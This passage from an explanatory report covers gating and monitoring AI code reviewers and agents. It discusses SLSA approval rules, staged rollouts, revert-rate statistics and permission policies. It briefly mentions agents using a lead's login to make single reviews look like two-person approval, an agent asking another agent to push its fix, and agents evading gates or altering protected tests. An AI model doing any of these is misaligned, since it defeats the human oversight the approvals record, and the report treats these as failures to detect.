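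Vercel and Intercom consulted compliance staff or auditors about AI approval, and both companies think auditors accept it. An auditor may accept it for SOC 2 even though it doesn't count as approval by one of the two people SLSA Level 4 requires. The auditor also has to know who or what gave each approval. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes at Bashi AI had reached production, and Manji expects an auditor would assume the technical lead had personally approved them.

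SLSA allows an organisation to exempt a "trusted robot" from a policy, for example to let a bot merge package updates without two reviewers. The text doesn't exclude AI reviewers, but it requires that no single party be able to influence the robot's identity or code. A reviewer that takes instructions from the branch it is reviewing seems unlikely to meet that condition. The exemption also doesn't make the robot's approval count as a person's.

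The two-person rule requires two trusted persons for each change, either the uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers. If an agent uploads a change under its own account, two people have to review it, but if the agent uses a developer's login, the change appears to need only one reviewer. In 185 of the 263 merges at Bashi AI, an agent opened the pull request through the lead's account and an engineer approved it. According to the record, two people agreed to each of those changes, but the engineer may have been the only person who looked at it.

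## Checking accepted changes after they are merged

A change can pass every check, carry a valid approval for the right revision and still fail once customers use it. Intercom says that most of its largest outages came from infrastructure faults, failures at outside companies and customers using the product in unexpected ways, rather than from changes to its product code. No reviewer could have found those causes in a diff. Reviewers also miss faults that are in the code. Clinton reports that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. An approval is therefore provisional until the change has been in real use for a while.

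### Testing between the merge and the release

The risk that two sound changes break each other grows with the number of merges. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September, or roughly one every three seconds. At the September rate, about 200 other changes would go in during a ten-minute test run. Anthropic's CI fetches about 25 million copies of the code a day, according to a passage quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post of the same name.

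A team with this problem can test merged changes in batches. CI runs the full test suite once for every 200 merges. If it fails, CI tests the version halfway through the batch to see which half contains the fault, then repeats this on that half until one change is left. Finding one bad change among 200 takes about eight more runs, and the team releases nothing from the batch to customers in the meantime. A test that fails intermittently can send the search into the wrong half.

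The merged code can then run in a staging environment, a copy of the live system that customers don't use. Anthropic has outside testers attack its major launches there. Clinton's team is also introducing AI-driven scans that continuously probe the running system for places where two services were built on conflicting assumptions. For example, the invoice export and the web server could each pass their own tests even though the export was written for a server that never keeps copies of files and the server keeps a copy of everything it sends.

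Another round of Anthropic's testing focuses on rules that must never be broken. Clinton's example is that user A can never read user B's data. The faulty invoice patch broke this rule.

### Releasing to a few customers first

In a gradual release, only a small share of customers get the new version at first:

1. The team runs the new version beside the old one and moves 1% of customers to it. Each customer stays on one version, since someone who switched back and forth might see an order appear and vanish.
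2. Another 1% stay on the old version as a comparison group. Yesterday's figures would be a poor comparison, because today might be the end of the month, when everyone exports invoices.
3. A program compares the two groups' errors, response times and results, such as the number of rows in each export.
4. If the new version is worse by more than a limit set beforehand, the program moves everyone back to the old version without waiting for a person. This is an automatic rollback.
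5. Otherwise the share rises to 10%, then 50%, then 100%, with a wait at each stage.

The Claude Code team at Anthropic releases its product in a similar order, as Wang (2026) describes in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. New code starts behind a feature flag and goes first to employees, then to customers who have chosen the latest version, and later to those on the stable one. Rootly recommends switching off the flag as the first response to a fault, because that often makes a revert unnecessary. In another post, Rootly describes a plan to trigger rollbacks automatically when errors use up a preset allowance, but does not yet claim that this works.

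A rare fault may not appear when a change is first released to a small group. Suppose a fault affects one request in 2,000, and the product handles 100,000 requests a day. If the change goes to 1% of traffic, there is a 61% chance that the fault doesn't appear on the first day. At 10%, that chance is below 1%.

Faults that involve two customers are much harder to find this way. The invoice patch leaked data only when two customers exported the same month within 30 seconds, and a tenth of the customers form only about a hundredth of the possible pairs. The 41 wrong responses in a day of full traffic would fall to about one every two or three days with 10% of customers, and one every eight months with 1%. None of them would count as an error, because the customer would receive a complete file, and the patch would look like an improvement because the file would arrive sooner than before.

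To catch this fault, the live program has to check the customer number on every invoice just before it sends the file. If one doesn't match, the program should raise an alarm instead of sending the file.

Someone also has to be available to respond if a released change causes problems. Intercom expects the engineer who ships a change to watch it go live and be ready to roll it back, but after an overnight run that engineer may be asleep. Automatic approval can push more merges outside working hours. After Vercel introduced it, the busiest time for merging moved from mid-afternoon to 6–10 p.m., and the weekend share of merges rose by 6.3 percentage points. A change made by an unattended agent can merge at night, but its release should wait until somebody is at work, unless it fixes something already broken.

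### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback, like a revert, doesn't reverse what the new code did while it was running.

| Damage | Why the old version doesn't repair it | What the team can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or overwritten data | The old code can't recreate the rows | Tested backups, and a delay of 30 days before anything marked as deleted really goes |
| Emails sent or cards charged | The customer already has the email or the charge | A queue that holds messages for a few minutes, and a limit on how many can go out in an hour |
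| A leaked password or access key | Anyone who copied it can still use it | A quick way to replace every key |
| Customers' private data shown to others | Nobody can make the recipient forget it | Logs that show who received what, so the company can tell those affected |
| Data saved in a new format | The old version may not be able to read it | An earlier release that can read both formats |

Gradual release limits the number of customers affected by a bad change, but it doesn't help when a single mistake can cause the full harm. For example, a leaked key to the live database is as dangerous after a release to 1% of customers as after a release to everyone.

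### How Anthropic keeps testing its AI reviewers

As well as monitoring the released change, a team has to check how reliable the reviewer that approved it is. Anthropic does this in three ways, according to Clinton. Every new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", posting comments for a person to approve, with no authority of its own. Staff also try to get malicious changes past it. Once a reviewer can approve changes, people review a sample of its approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones.

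The sample is especially valuable because it can reveal faults that nobody has noticed in use. Suppose a team's AI reviewer approves 1,000 changes in a month, and people recheck some of each kind, chosen at random:

| Kind of change | Approved | Rechecked | Faulty changes found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and styling | 800 | 40 (5%) | 1 | 20 |
| Ordinary features | 180 | 45 (25%) | 2 | 8 |
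| Code that many features share | 20 | 20 (100%) | 1 | 1 |

The team found 4 faulty changes among the 105 it checked, but that doesn't mean 3.8% of all approvals were wrong, because it deliberately checked a larger share of some kinds of change. Scaling each row up to all the changes of that kind gives an estimate of 29 faulty changes in 1,000, or 2.9%. Most of that estimate comes from a single fault among 40 styling changes, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. The estimate also leaves out any faults the people checking the changes missed.

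The programme is sensible, but readers can't tell from this account how well it works, because Clinton doesn't say how large Anthropic's sample is, how many malicious changes got through or what a reviewer must do to leave shadow mode.

Wang reports results from the Claude Code team, which wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. The team uses reverts and incidents to judge how far it can pursue this goal, because if they rise as review time falls, it has only moved work from reviewing to repairing. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

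That is a good sign, though the number of reverts may still have grown. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by 40%, the team would have made 20% more reverts. Anthropic also released several new models during those months, so better code may explain as much of the fall as better review.

### Intercom's revert rates

Intercom first let its AI reviewer approve just over 100 changes, and reverted none of them. During the first four weeks of wider use, Intercom shipped 497 changes that Claude had written and the AI reviewer had approved, without human review.

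The company's most striking figures compare code by author:

| Revert rate at Intercom | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Backend (code that runs on the company's servers) | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend (code that runs in the customer's browser) | 0.22% | 2.00% |

Intercom's figures don't compare AI approval with human approval, although the company presents the tenfold gap as evidence for its automated review. Agents are involved in over 93% of its changes, but the AI reviewer approves about 19% on its own, so people presumably approved most of the AI-written code as well.

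The figures also don't show that agents write better code, because people may have kept the harder work. If easy changes had a 0.3% chance of being reverted and hard ones an 8% chance, whoever wrote them, agents would have a lower revert rate than people just by making a larger share of easy changes.

| | Easy changes | Hard changes | Expected reverts | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, 1,000 changes | 970 | 30 | 5.3 | 0.53% |
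| People, 1,000 changes | 340 | 660 | 53.8 | 5.38% |

In this invented case, agents and people are equally good, and the difference in their tasks alone produces almost exactly Intercom's backend figures. Nobody outside the company knows whether the real tasks differed this much. But the AI reviewer refuses large changes, so the changes accepted without human review were not a typical mix.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests in public projects for 90 days. Projects reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and changes by Devin about 1.3 times as often. For Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, the difference from human changes was too small to distinguish from chance.

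Intercom has a better measure, downtime from faulty code changes, which counts harm to customers directly. This downtime fell by 35% while the number of releases doubled. But the company was changing many other things at the time to double its productivity, so the drop can't all be attributed to AI approval.

A fairer way to test the reviewer would be to have a person also review a random sample of the changes that qualify for automatic approval. The sampled changes and the rest would then contain a similar mix of easy and hard work.

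### What reverts leave out

A team reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. It is often easier to write a small fix and keep the rest. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a finding that 3.68% of agents' pull requests are followed by a fix within 30 days, a higher rate than for people's. A team that counted only reverts would miss these cases.

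Other faults take longer to show up. The shop's missing gift-card sales could go unnoticed for months. A security hole may cause no trouble until an attacker finds it. A second copy of the address function works until someone corrects only one of the copies.

Poor structure can also build up without any single change looking wrong. At Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, the main codebase doubled in sixteen and a half months, after taking nearly three years to double the previous time. AI helped to write or review most of the new code. The growth may reflect useful features, but developers now have twice as much code to understand, and revert rates don't measure that added work.

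Studies disagree about how agents' code fares after it is merged. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) summarises one in which agents' code lasted about as long as people's but needed corrections at about 1.5 times the rate. In another, developers mostly edited AI-generated files to add features and human-written files to fix bugs, which suggests that the AI-generated files needed less correction. The studies differ in whether they track single lines, whole files or pull requests, and in whether they combine all agents or separate them.

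A team can count the fixes that follow its own changes within 90 days, as well as the reverts. It also needs ways to find faults that customers don't report. Anthropic regularly scans its code and outside packages, stages attacks on itself and pays outsiders who report security holes.

### How much a clean record shows

A team that has reverted none of its automatically approved changes may conclude that the true rate is zero. In Vercel's trial, none of the 671 unreviewed changes was reverted. When there are no failures among n changes, the upper end of the Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown rate, is

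z² ÷ (n + z²)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 671 changes this gives 3.84 ÷ 674.84, or about 0.6%. If the true rate were 0.6%, a team would still see 671 clean changes in a row about 2% of the time.

The rule of three is a quicker estimate. If each change has a chance p of failing, the chance that n changes in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so n successes in a row would be surprising if the failure rate were higher than that.

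| Changes with no failure | Highest plausible rate, rule of three | Highest plausible rate, Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3.7% |
| 671 | 0.45% | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.013% |

The Wilson limits are higher because they allow for a less likely run of luck. By either method, Intercom's pilot of just over 100 changes can't rule out a revert rate of nearly 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 changes with no reverts by the rule of three and about 3,800 by Wilson. Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how much damage a bad change does, since one leak of customers' invoices in every 1,000 changes matters far more than one misplaced button.

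Comparing two groups is harder still. Vercel reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people had reviewed and none of the 671 that skipped review. Suppose review made no difference, so that the two reverts could have fallen on any of the 1,184 changes. The chance that both fell in the reviewed group is

513/1,184 × 512/1,183 ≈ 0.19

Such a result would happen by chance nearly one time in five. If skipping review raised the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, a trial would need nearly 6,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

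All these calculations assume that future changes will resemble past ones. If agents start taking on harder tasks, or a new model replaces the old one, the record describes work the team no longer does.

### When to widen, narrow or withdraw permission

A team should write its rule before it has results, because people are tempted to explain away the first bad result. Each permission should cover only one kind of change, so that an agent isn't allowed to change the payment code because of its good record on help pages. The numbers below are starting points for a team that normally reverts about 1% of its changes.

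| What happens | What the team does |
|---|---|
| A new AI reviewer starts, or an existing one gets a new kind of change | The reviewer only comments, and a person approves every change |
| The reviewer would have approved 300 changes, and people found no serious fault in them | It may approve that kind of change, and people recheck 20% |
| It reaches 3,000 approvals with no serious fault found | People recheck 5% |
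| Six or more of the last 200 changes needed a revert | A person approves that kind of change again until the team knows the cause |
| One change leaks private data or destroys records | The team withdraws permission for that kind of change and rechecks similar approvals |
| An agent gets round the gate, alters a protected test or uses a person's login | The team withdraws that agent's permissions and searches the log for earlier cases |

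If 300 changes have no serious faults, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the serious-fault rate is below about 1%. That is good enough for changes that are easy to undo. For changes that could do lasting damage, even 3,000 may be too few, and a person should keep approving them. A single leak is enough to act on. The limit for reverts is six, which avoids most false alarms, since a team with a true revert rate of 1% would reach it in fewer than 2% of groups of 200 changes.

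Narrowing should happen automatically, because the faulty process would keep running while people waited for a meeting. Widening should require approval from a named person, preferably someone whose performance isn't judged by how fast changes are merged.

A newer model is usually better on average, but it may do things the old one never did, like the Anthropic agent that asked another agent to push its fix. The safest rule would be to restart the count with every new model, but a team that merged changes at Vercel's rate and adopted every new Anthropic model would never finish counting. Vercel merges about 230 changes a week without a reviewer, so reaching 3,000 would take about 13 weeks. Willison's chart of Anthropic's releases shows new models on nine dates between 5 February and 1 September 2026, or about one every four weeks.

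The team can get an answer sooner by replaying old work before the switch. It runs the new reviewer on several hundred past changes with known outcomes and on its collection of planted faults. If an upgrade affects the agent that writes the code, the team gives the new model some past tasks and has people examine the results, including what it did outside the repository. The new model then works in shadow mode for a few weeks while the old one keeps its permission. If the new model does at least as well on the same cases, it can take over the low-risk changes, with people again rechecking 20% of them. The team follows the same steps when someone rewrites a reviewer's instructions or gives an agent a new tool, since either can change its behaviour as much as a new model would.
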